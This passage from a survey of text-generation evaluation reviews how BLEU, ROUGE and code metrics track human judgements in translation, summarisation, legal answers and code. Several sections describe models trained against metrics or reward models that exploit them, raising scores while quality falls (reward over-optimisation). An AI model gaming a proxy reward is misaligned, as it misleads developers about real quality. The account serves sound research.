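Developers usually want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. A correlation across many systems does not directly show this, so Mathur and colleagues also compared all the 2019 systems in pairs. When two systems' BLEU scores differed significantly by up to 3 points (a point is 0.01 BLEU), raters saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Most papers published at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 points. Between 3 and 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were still of similar quality. When BLEU showed no significant difference, raters still found one system better in half of the pairs.

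Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, ran the same kind of test on Microsoft's own records, which held 2.3 million sentence ratings of 4,380 systems. Paid bilingual raters scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the source text, without seeing a reference. The researchers measured a metric's accuracy as the share of system pairs that it put in the same order as the raters did:

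accuracy = pairs ordered the same way / all pairs

BLEU agreed with human raters about which system was better in 74.6% of 3,344 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On the 1,717 pairs in which raters saw a significant difference, agreement was 88.2% for BLEU and 96.5% for COMET, a learned metric. BLEU gave the wrong system the higher score in 203 of those pairs, and in half of these errors the two BLEU scores differed by at least 1.3 points. Many researchers had long treated gaps of one or two points as reliable.

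BLEU may also have led Microsoft to reject better models. The company's developers normally sent a new model to human raters only if its BLEU score had improved. In 333 rounds of rating, the raters compared the previous year's best model, the latest model and a competitor's system. When both systems in a pair were Microsoft's, BLEU agreed with the raters on 99.4% of 161 pairs, the highest rate among twelve metrics. When one was a competitor's, BLEU agreed on 90.7% of 246 pairs, compared with 98.4% for COMET.

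The filter alone could produce that difference. Suppose developers build ten models that people would all prefer to the old one, but BLEU falls for three of them. If the developers drop those three, raters see only the other seven, and BLEU agrees with human preference in every recorded comparison.

Kocmi and colleagues call this indirect evidence. Ten of the other eleven metrics also scored above 95% on the in-house pairs, so those pairs may simply have been easy to order. To settle the question, Microsoft would have had to ask people to rate the rejected models.

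They also combined WMT's published correlations with human ratings for 2013 to 2020. BLEU did not beat ChrF, an overlap metric that counts character sequences instead of words, in any year. In 2019, for example, the average correlation across languages was 0.91 for BLEU and 0.95 for ChrF.

### Rewriting the references

All these studies kept the references fixed. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, changed the references and kept the BLEU formula. Translators often keep the word order and sentence structure of the source, a style linguists call "translationese". A system that also translates phrase by phrase scores higher against a reference in that style than one that writes natural sentences.

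In one study, linguists rewrote WMT's German reference translations as freely as possible without changing the meaning. When BLEU was recalculated with these paraphrases for the 22 English–German systems from 2019, Kendall's τ between BLEU and the human ranking rose from 0.72 to 0.79. For the 2018 systems, it rose from 0.75 to 0.91. The BLEU scores fell by about two thirds, because free paraphrases share few phrases with any translation. The system that people rated best fell from 43.6 points to 15.1, but its BLEU rank among the seven systems that people rated highest rose from sixth to first.

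Freitag and colleagues also tested three systems of their own. The first was trained only on human translations. The second added automatic post-editing, in which another model rewrites the output to sound more natural. The third used back-translation, which creates extra training data by machine-translating German text into English.

| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
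|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the original reference, the system that people liked least had the highest BLEU score. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked the systems in the same order as people did, though the gaps were only 0.2 points.

The matching phrases suggest why paraphrasing the references helps. For the best 2019 system, the 4-gram that most often matched the original references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. Against the paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". Paraphrasing had removed from the references many stock phrases that any competent system would produce.

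Raters gave the paraphrases lower marks for accuracy than the original references, 81.8 against 85.3, so a more accurate reference does not always make BLEU more reliable. Adding a second ordinary reference did not help much either. BLEU's τ was 0.72 with WMT's reference, 0.76 with a newly commissioned one and 0.75 with both. *References Matter* found that extra references made rankings of summarisation systems more stable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong if all the references share the same bias.

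### Summaries

Summaries vary more than translations because each writer also chooses what to include. In *SummEval* (2021), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had three experts and five crowd workers rate each of the dataset's CNN/DailyMail summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. At system level, ROUGE generally agreed least with the experts on coherence. This is plausible because coherence depends on how sentences connect, which is hard to judge from shared phrases.

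Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, argued that system-level correlations between ROUGE and human ratings don't match how developers use ROUGE. They computed each system's ROUGE score on the full test set instead of only the summaries that people had rated, which made the estimates more precise. They then looked only at pairs of systems with close ROUGE scores, since scores are usually close when a paper reports an improvement. For those pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was near zero.

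A respectable overall correlation with human ratings can hide ROUGE's failure to rank similar systems. Sixteen systems form 120 pairs. Suppose 60 pairs have human ratings that are far apart and ROUGE orders all of them correctly, while the other 60 have close ratings and ROUGE orders only half of them correctly, as expected by chance. It then orders 90 pairs correctly and 30 wrongly, so Kendall's τ is (90 − 30) / 120 = 0.5, even though ROUGE wouldn't help a developer choose between two similar systems.

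### Legal answers and open-ended questions

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested recent language models on German law exams. For each of 15 cases, they selected one answer by an unaided person, one by a person who could use AI, and one by a model. Three graders marked each of the 45 answers out of 100 without knowing where it came from. BLEU correlated at 0.70 with the average grade and ROUGE at 0.68. These correlations are at the level of individual outputs, where overlap metrics usually do worst.

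A correlation of 0.70 across 45 independent answers has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.82. These answers came from only 15 cases, so the uncertainty is probably greater. The graders' highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by 24 points on average. Answer length may explain some of the correlation, which weakened but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for length.

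Correlations were lower on larger sets of answers, though an LLM judge graded those answers. BLEU correlated with the judge's grades at 0.58 for 180 model answers to the same 15 cases, 0.42 for nearly 7,000 answers to published exam cases, and 0.13 for about 6,400 short answers on legal principles.

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, took questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for opinions and stories. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered 11,528 of the questions in under 50 words. The researchers used the posted replies, a median of 14 per question, as references and kept each answer's highest score against any of them. For comparison, they also scored each question's replies against a model's answer to a different question.

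The models' answers scored higher than mismatched answers on both metrics. The five models averaged 21.1 to 22.6 points on a version of BLEU that counts only single words, and mismatched answers averaged 16.6. On ROUGE-L, the models averaged 16.7 to 21.8 and mismatched answers 12.3. The differences between models were generally smaller. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, was below 0.14 for every pair of models on single-word BLEU. The largest value on ROUGE-L was 0.40, and the two models with the highest ROUGE-L scores also wrote the shortest answers.

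The study has no human ratings. The five models may be about equally good, in which case their similar BLEU scores are accurate. Three LLM judges also found little difference between the models. So the study shows that overlap scores can detect whether an answer is on topic, but it can't show whether they would miss a real difference in quality.

### Why the results differ between tasks

The number of acceptable answers varies widely between tasks. A German law student must name the rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and state the result, usually in that order. A good answer therefore has to use much of the reference's vocabulary, including the same statutes. By contrast, one Reddit question asked for a new name for Earth, and a model suggested "Globus Terra Prime". No set of reference replies could include every good suggestion, and matching one of them would be weak evidence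 of quality.

BLEU also matches human ratings less closely when systems can choose what content to include. In the weather study, its correlation with clarity ratings was 0.86 when the sources all described the same wind changes, but 0.58 when some programs could choose which changes to mention. In the second case, a low score could result from clumsy wording or a different choice of facts, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Translation is closer to the first case because the source text fixes the content.

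Translations can differ from their references in style. On transcripts of parliamentary discussions, Kocmi and colleagues found that BLEU agreed with human ratings about which system was better in only 61.5% of 78 pairs, compared with 88.2% across all their material. They suspect that speakers' hesitations and broken sentences led systems to produce text that did not match the fluent references.

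Answer length probably matters too. The models' answers to the 15 law cases averaged roughly 700 to 2,400 words. Answers that long have hundreds of n-grams, so one synonym that doesn't match the reference hardly affects the score, much as errors on single sentences cancel out over a test set. The short answers on legal principles averaged about 50 to 170 words and had to reach a yes-or-no decision. As with "rose" and "fell", a single word could reverse the answer while barely changing its BLEU score.

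The raters' instructions also affect how closely their ratings match overlap scores. The German graders used marking criteria based on the same expert solution that supplied the BLEU reference, so they too rewarded answers that resembled it. Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some correlation likely for any competent grader. Microsoft's raters saw only the source text and the translation, which is closer to the position of someone deciding whether to use a draft. A lawyer who asks a model for a legal opinion has no expert solution to compare it with, and may accept a sound argument that the exam's author never considered.

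## Experiments on reader preference and on tuning systems for overlap

The correlation studies compared existing systems' scores with human ratings. Other researchers ran experiments in which they showed readers summaries from a new kind of system, replaced the references, or trained a system to raise its own BLEU or ROUGE score. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2023, and newer systems have replaced the ones they tested. The training experiments are still relevant because developers still train language models to raise automatic scores.

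### Readers preferred the system with the lowest ROUGE scores

Until about 2022, developers built the best summarisation systems by fine-tuning. They trained a general language model further on many thousands of articles with reference summaries, so it learned to imitate the references. OpenAI's GPT-3 needed only an instruction to summarise the article in a given number of sentences. Goyal and colleagues compared it with BRIO, a fine-tuned model with the best published scores, and T0, which had learned many tasks, including summarisation from the standard datasets.

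The researchers used 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022, because GPT-3 might have seen older test articles during its training. Sixty people judged the summaries for each outlet. Each person read five articles, so three people judged every article. For each article, they saw all three summaries and picked the best and the worst, with more than one choice allowed for each. The researchers did not define quality, and asked people to choose based on what they would like to see while browsing the web.

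| | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN articles: chosen as best | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| CNN articles: chosen as worst | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| BBC articles: chosen as best | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| BBC articles: chosen as worst | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| ROUGE-L × 100, CNN test set | 31.4 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| ROUGE-L × 100, XSum (BBC) test set | 41.0 | 35.8 | 20.6 |

The percentages are based on majority votes of the three judges, and ties make some rows add up to more than 100. GPT-3 won both comparisons by more than 20 percentage points, but its ROUGE-L score was about 7 points below BRIO's on CNN articles and 20 points below on BBC articles. Earlier studies had suggested that differences of 5 points or more matched human preference.

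The ROUGE scores come from 500 older articles per dataset, which had references, while people voted on summaries of the 2022 articles. The study therefore can't show that ROUGE misjudged any particular summary. But the same three systems produced both sets of summaries. T0 outscored GPT-3 on ROUGE-L by 4 to 15 points on the three datasets it had trained on. On the fourth, Newsroom, which T0 had not trained on, GPT-3 was slightly ahead, 22.2 to 21.4. This pattern suggests that much of a system's advantage on ROUGE came from practice at writing like the references.

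Readers mostly gave reasons related to content. They rejected BRIO's BBC summaries for misleading or incorrect information, even though the researchers had already replaced BRIO's most obvious failures. They faulted T0's CNN summaries for being short and for quoting irrelevant details while missing the main points. GPT-3's summaries were also the longest, which may have helped. They were about 68 words for a CNN article, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0.

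Readers often disagreed. The three judges unanimously chose GPT-3's summary as best for fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one judge chose BRIO's for more than 60% of the CNN articles. GPT-3 had a clear lead across 100 articles, but that lead poorly predicts which summary a particular reader would accept.

Goyal and colleagues also tested seven reference-free metrics, which compare a summary only with its article. Six of them ranked the systems on XSum in the same order as the BBC readers had, but none matched the CNN readers' order. Several gave GPT-3 low scores for factual accuracy on CNN articles, though the researchers rarely found a factual error in its summaries. Summaries that used more of their own wording tended to score lower. Two of the metrics, FactCC and DAE, were trained with reference summaries as examples of accurate ones, so they gave higher scores to the same style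 as ROUGE does.

### Better references

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, commissioned new references to test whether ROUGE would do better with references that readers liked.

The researchers first had crowd workers rate summaries of 200 articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Three workers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Workers judged only 37% of the XSum references faithful, compared with 97% of the summaries by a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. When the researchers put five XSum references into that model's prompt as examples, the share of its summaries judged faithful fell to 77%.

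ROUGE-L agreed closely with readers' ratings only for qualities on which readers rated the references well. On XSum, readers gave the references low ratings for faithfulness and relevance, and the system-level Kendall's τ between ROUGE-L and the ratings was −0.27 for faithfulness and 0.30 for relevance. The references did well on coherence, for which τ was 0.71. On CNN/DailyMail, where readers found the references more relevant than those in XSum, τ for relevance was 0.72.

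The researchers then hired six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Crowd workers rated a sample of these summaries on the same scales.

| Source of the summary | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| GPT-3 | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Original references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |

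The correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum changed from negative to clearly positive when the freelancers' summaries were used as references. Zhang and colleagues call this an initial study. It covers one metric, one dataset and one quality, but its result matches what Freitag and colleagues found when they rewrote translation references.

Even with good references, readers disagreed about which summary was better. The freelancers mostly paraphrased, and the passages they copied from an article averaged about two words, compared with twelve for GPT-3. Five new judges and one of the freelancers compared 100 pairs without knowing who had written which summary, and overall they liked the two equally. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But individual judges had consistent preferences. The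 freelancer among them, who had paraphrased in their own summaries, preferred GPT-3's in 57% of the pairs. ROUGE would have given lower scores to summaries that copied more than the reference did, even though these readers were evenly split on that question of taste.

### Training a translation system for BLEU

Training a system to raise a score is a harder test of the score than measuring its correlation with human judgments, because training rewards any text that scores well, even if it does so for reasons unrelated to quality.

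Ordinary training gives a system a source sentence and adjusts the system to assign more probability to each successive word of the reference translation. In reinforcement learning, the system writes whole texts, a formula gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring texts more probable.

Google tried this on the neural translation system it was building in 2016. As Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, explain, BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, so they used a variant called GLEU. It pools all n-grams from one to four words and takes the lower of two ratios:

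GLEU = min(matches / n-grams in the output, matches / n-grams in the reference)

In the aspirin example, the dangerous Candidate A has 16 matches among its 22 n-grams, and the reference has 26 n-grams, so its GLEU is 16/26, or 0.62. The correct Candidate B has 2 matches and gets 0.08. Training on this reward would push a system towards the dangerous sentence. Google combined the reward with some ordinary training and stopped when BLEU no longer improved on a separate set of sentences.

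Bilingual raters then scored 500 English–French translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| System | BLEU × 100 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The move to a neural system raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. At that rate, the extra 0.81 BLEU points from reinforcement learning would have raised the rating by about 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02.

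Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons why reinforcement learning raised BLEU but not human ratings. The sample was small, the gain in BLEU may have been too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match the quality that people perceive. Their data can't show which of these applies, and the 0.02 drop in ratings is no evidence that the training did harm. For English–German, the training raised BLEU by about 0.4 points on the development sentences, but on the test set the score fell from 24.67 to 24.60. Because the benefit was in doubt, Google left reinforcement learning out of its later tests on production data.

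### Training a summariser for ROUGE

The clearest case of a score rising while quality fell comes from Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. Their system wrote two summaries of each training article. For one it always took the most probable next word, and for the other it drew words at random according to their probabilities. With r as the ROUGE-L score of each summary, training minimised

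L_RL = (r_most probable − r_random) × log p(random summary)

If the random summary scores higher, the bracket is negative, so training lowers L_RL by making that summary more probable. If it scores lower, training makes it less probable. The formula does not refer to grammar or to the article.

The researchers also trained a version on a weighted sum of L_RL and the ordinary loss. Five crowd workers then rated each system's summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

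| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The system trained only for ROUGE-L had the best scores and the worst ratings. Its summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix includes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends in isolated words. That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the ordinary system's readable summary of the same article scored 41.6.

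The formula shows why fragments pay. If m words match, c is the length of the summary and r the length of the reference, then F1 = 2m / (c + r). Suppose the system adds one stray word that has a probability q of matching. On average the score rises if

q > m / (c + r)

and the right-hand side is half the current F1. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, it pays to add any word with better than about a one in five chance of extending the match, whether or not it belongs to a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

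The combined training worked better than either kind alone. The ordinary loss rewards a system for predicting what a person would write next, so it kept the text grammatical while ROUGE-L guided the choice of content. ROUGE was therefore useful as one part of the training signal. But the least readable of the three systems scored highest on ROUGE, so a paper that reported only ROUGE would have presented it as the best. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that using ROUGE as both the reward and the test probably amplifies its faults.

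### Training on readers' choices

If ROUGE is a poor reward, people's choices are an obvious alternative. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid labellers at OpenAI to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and released about 65,000 of these comparisons. They trained a reward model to predict which summary a labeller would prefer, then used its output as the reward in reinforcement learning.

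The people who wrote the posts also wrote the reference summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to these references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an ordinarily trained model ten times its size. The feedback-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the ordinary ones.

The researchers also measured how often ROUGE picked the summary that a labeller preferred. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so guessing would be right half the time.

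| Agreement with a labeller on summaries from | Another labeller | Reward model | Choosing the longer summary | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 1.3 billion parameters | 69% | 71% | 54% | 58% |
| Ordinary model, 6.7 billion | 71% | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| Feedback-trained model, 6.7 billion | 60% | 62% | 56% | 50% |

For the best model, ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences no better than chance, and choosing the longer summary was more accurate. Part of the drop in accuracy was not due to ROUGE, because labellers also agreed with each other less on this model's summaries (an estimated 60%, with a standard error of about 6 points), probably because the differences were small or matters of taste. But the reward model still did 12 points better than chance, so the preferences were partly predictable, though no longer by ROUGE.

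Stiennon and colleagues then compared the metrics as optimization targets, using a method called best-of-N. A model writes N summaries of a post, a metric scores them, and the highest-scoring one goes to the labellers. The model isn't retrained, so N alone determines how strongly the output is optimized for the metric. The researchers tested values of N up to 2,048. Selecting by ROUGE helped at first, but labellers' preference for the selected summaries peaked at a smaller N than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE did worse even though, unlike the reward models, it used the reference summary.

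The feedback-trained models did better partly because they wrote longer summaries, which labellers tended to prefer. After a statistical adjustment for length, labellers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before the adjustment. At that size, length accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and ordinary training.

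*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) later analysed a sample of the same judgements to see what else had driven them. The researchers grouped the summaries by length and had GPT-4 check each one for features such as clarity, style and invented facts. They then ranked all these features, counting a win for a feature each time readers preferred a summary that had it. The features readers liked most varied with the kind of text, but the ones they liked least were more consistent: extreme brevity, too much material off the main topic, and invented facts. ROUGE can penalise brevity through recall, but it does not check facts. Most of the features depend on GPT-4's labels, so any errors in those labels affect the ranking.

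The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the shorter version less than two thirds of the time, while people preferred it about 76% of the time. When the summary was just the post's title, the model preferred the title written once to the title written twice only 58% of the time.

Models trained with reinforcement learning exploited such weaknesses. In one test, the researchers optimized several models to different degrees against an early version of the reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries in labellers' judgment, but further optimization made labellers like them less, even though the reward model's predictions stayed high. Eventually, those predictions were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences. Optimizing for ROUGE produced the same pattern, but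 the decline began sooner.

### Why the gap widens under pressure

A proxy is a quantity that developers measure in place of the one they care about. BLEU, ROUGE and the scores from a learned reward model are all proxies for what readers want. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When this happens in training, developers call it over-optimisation.

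Some of the effect is plain arithmetic. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of a text's true quality and an independent error, both with an average of zero. The texts with the highest scores tend to have high quality, but they also tend to have lucky errors. If both parts follow a normal distribution, then

expected quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality has a variance of 1 and the proxy's error has a variance of 3, the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.5, which is respectable for an overlap metric on single texts. On average, only a quarter of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. The table gives the average result of choosing the text with the highest proxy score from N texts.

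| N | Proxy score of the winner | Its true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Quality still improves in this example. It can fall, as it did with ROUGE-L training, only if the correlation between overlap and quality breaks down. Among summaries from an ordinary system, those that overlap more with the reference tend to have better content. Strings of fragments are too rare among these summaries to affect the correlation much. Training for ROUGE-L makes such strings common, and the correlation no longer holds for them.

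Overlap is also mostly a by-product of quality. Good translations of the same text share phrases because they express the same meaning, so adding those phrases but not the meaning raises the score without improving the translation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for people. Its scores, which they called the gold reward, counted as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised against the small ones. They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which grows as a tuned system's outputs become less like the original system's. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

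KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With d as the square root of KL, the gold reward R followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here α is the initial rate of gain and β measures how quickly the proxy fails. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also improved results, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

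Developers can slow the decline by collecting new judgements on the tuned system's current outputs and training a new reward model on them. If the coefficients stay the same from round to round, splitting the total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final quality. BLEU and ROUGE can't be retrained this way because their formulas are fixed, so developers can only supply better references or stop tuning early.

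The study's main limitation is that it uses a model in place of people. Real readers may be less consistent than the model, and the curve doesn't account for any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

### What later work has added

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far developers can push a reward model trained on a given amount of data. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they proved that the gain in true quality is at most

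σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. The data term has a simple origin. Comparisons carry no information about answers that never appeared in them, and M comparisons contain at most 2M answers. Even a perfect judge could do no more than choose the best of the suitable ones, and the best of many normally distributed values rises very slowly as their number grows. If p is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling from 3.3σ to 4.5σ, about 37%. A KL limit much above log(pM) adds no possible gain and increases the risk of over-optimisation.

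The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others, which is not true of real text. The researchers therefore also tested the formula, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Overlap rewards have also had a partial revival. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU against one or more reference answers as the only reward for training models to follow general instructions, and found it surprisingly effective. It compared this with training on rewards from an 8-billion-parameter reward model and on random rewards. Before any training, it also found that BLEU agreed with human judgements about as often as powerful reward models did. BLEU agreed with the reward models most on writing and code and poorly on mathematics, probably because equivalent mathematical expressions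 can look quite different.

The models' different starting points may explain why this result differs from the garbled racing report. The 2017 summariser learned to write from its summarisation data alone, and its references were bullet points from news sites. A modern language model already writes fluently before reinforcement learning begins, so modest training towards a good reference may improve its content before it damages the grammar. That explanation is untested, and a longer training run could still go past the peak that Gao and colleagues described.

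*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared several overlap metrics as rewards for a model that answers questions about recorded speech. Training on BLEU, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L or METEOR (a metric that also counts shared words) gave the best score on the metric used as the reward, usually with worse scores on the others. Training on BLEU gave the best average across all of them. The experiment compares metrics with each other, so it can't show which version listeners would prefer. Developers can still use a second metric as an easy check. If training on ROUGE-L raises ROUGE-L while BLEU falls, at least part of the gain is specific to the ROUGE-L formula.

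## Generated code: similarity, unit tests and programmers' judgements

The studies of translations and summaries relied on people to decide which text was better. Researchers can also check code by running it. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Researchers can therefore ask whether generated code resembles a reference program, whether it works, and whether programmers find it useful, and the answers often differ.

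### A wrong program with a high score

Suppose a programmer wants the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list called `xs`. The reference is `return max(xs) - min(xs)`. One candidate, the plus version, is `return max(xs) + min(xs)`. The other, the sorting version, sorts the list on one line with `ys = sorted(xs)` and subtracts the first item from the last on the next with `return ys[-1] - ys[0]`. For the numbers 3, 8 and 5, the reference and the sorting version return 5, and the plus version returns 11.

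Scoring software splits each program into tokens, meaning names, numbers, operators and brackets. The reference has ten.

| | Plus version (wrong) | Sorting version (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 17 |
| Tokens shared with the reference | 9 | 5 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| BLEU precisions, p₁ to p₄ | 9/10, 7/9, 5/8, 3/7 | 5/17, 2/16, 1/15, 0/14 |
| BLEU | **0.66** | **0** |

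An incorrect program can score higher than a correct one on both BLEU and ROUGE. This can happen even more easily with code than with prose, because programs with quite different structures can behave identically. Renaming every variable also changes many of a program's tokens without changing its behaviour.

Unit tests check a program only on the inputs that someone chose. A test with the numbers 3, 8 and 5 distinguishes the two candidates, but a test with 0, 4 and 9 does not, because adding 0 and subtracting 0 give the same result.

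### Unit tests and pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) presented Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on Python files from GitHub, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem has a short description of what a function should do, a reference solution and unit tests (7.7 per problem on average). The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the model had trained on much of GitHub, which already holds solutions to many published problems.

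A language model can give a different answer each time, so HumanEval results come as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Generating exactly k programs and checking them gives an estimate that varies a lot by luck. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

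pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 programs pass, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.67 here and is too low on average.

A version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. The higher figure applies only if something can pick out the working program, and a programmer typing in an editor usually has no tests ready to do that. When the researchers chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, they solved 44.5% of the problems. For a tool that shows one suggestion at a time, pass@1 is the relevant number.

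Chen and colleagues also computed the BLEU score of every sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex against the reference solutions. They plotted the scores of correct and incorrect programs separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two groups overlapped considerably, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. A program that fails a test must behave differently from the reference, so the high-scoring failures were real errors.

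The researchers compared individual programs written for the same problem. They did not measure whether models with higher average BLEU scores solve more problems, and averaging could hide many of these errors, as it did for translation systems.

### Metrics designed for code

BLEU treats a program as a string of words. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, proposed a weighted average of four scores:

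- Ordinary BLEU.
- A single-token precision in which the programming language's keywords, such as `return`, count five times as much as other tokens.
- A syntax match. A parser turns each program into a tree that records how its parts fit inside one another, and the score is the share of the reference's sub-trees that also occur in the candidate. The researchers drop the leaves of the tree, which hold the names of variables and functions.
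- A data-flow match. This is the share of the reference's links between variables, such as "y gets its value from x", that also occur in the candidate.

The data-flow match detects errors that the other three miss. In one of the paper's examples, a function that should return the mean of a list returns the wrong variable. Its BLEU score is 95.47 out of 100 and its syntax match is 100, but its data flow differs from the reference's.

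Two more of the paper's examples, both in Java, show how much the additions help. One candidate has the wrong return type, an undeclared variable and a missing closing brace, so it cannot compile. The other is a correct program that uses a different variable name. BLEU gives them nearly the same score, 75.4 and 75.7. CodeBLEU gives them 69.7 and 88.0, which ranks them correctly but still gives a high score to code that will not run.

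CodeBLEU makes the plus version look better than BLEU does. Its tree and data flow are the same as the reference's, because the operator sign is a leaf and both programs use `xs` in the same way. The keyword-weighted precision is 13/14. With the weights that Ren and colleagues recommend, which are 0.1 for each of the two token scores and 0.4 for each of the other two,

CodeBLEU = 0.1 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.96

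To validate the metric, the researchers asked ten people who knew Java and C# to rate programs from 1 to 5, then computed system-level Pearson correlations.

| | Writing code from a description | Translating Java into C# | Fixing bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match with the reference | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |

Each of these high coefficients comes from only three or four systems. On every task, the systems' order was the same under all three metrics as in the programmers' ratings, so the coefficients differ only in how closely the gaps between the systems' metric scores match the gaps between their ratings. Ren and colleagues also chose their recommended weights by comparing correlations on these same ratings, and had no separate ratings to check them against.

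In the bug-fixing results, the three systems had BLEU scores between 90 and 93 out of 100, but programmers gave them average ratings between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5. A bug fix usually changes only a few tokens, so a program that leaves the bug in place overlaps almost completely with the reference and can still get a high BLEU score.

Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, tested BLEU on code translated automatically from one programming language to another. BLEU correlated at 0.583 with people's judgements of whether the translated code kept its meaning, which the researchers considered weak. Their own metric, RUBY, reached 0.775. RUBY compares graphs of how the parts of each program depend on one another. If it can't build those graphs, it compares syntax trees, and if it can't build those either, it counts the token edits needed to turn one program into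 the other.

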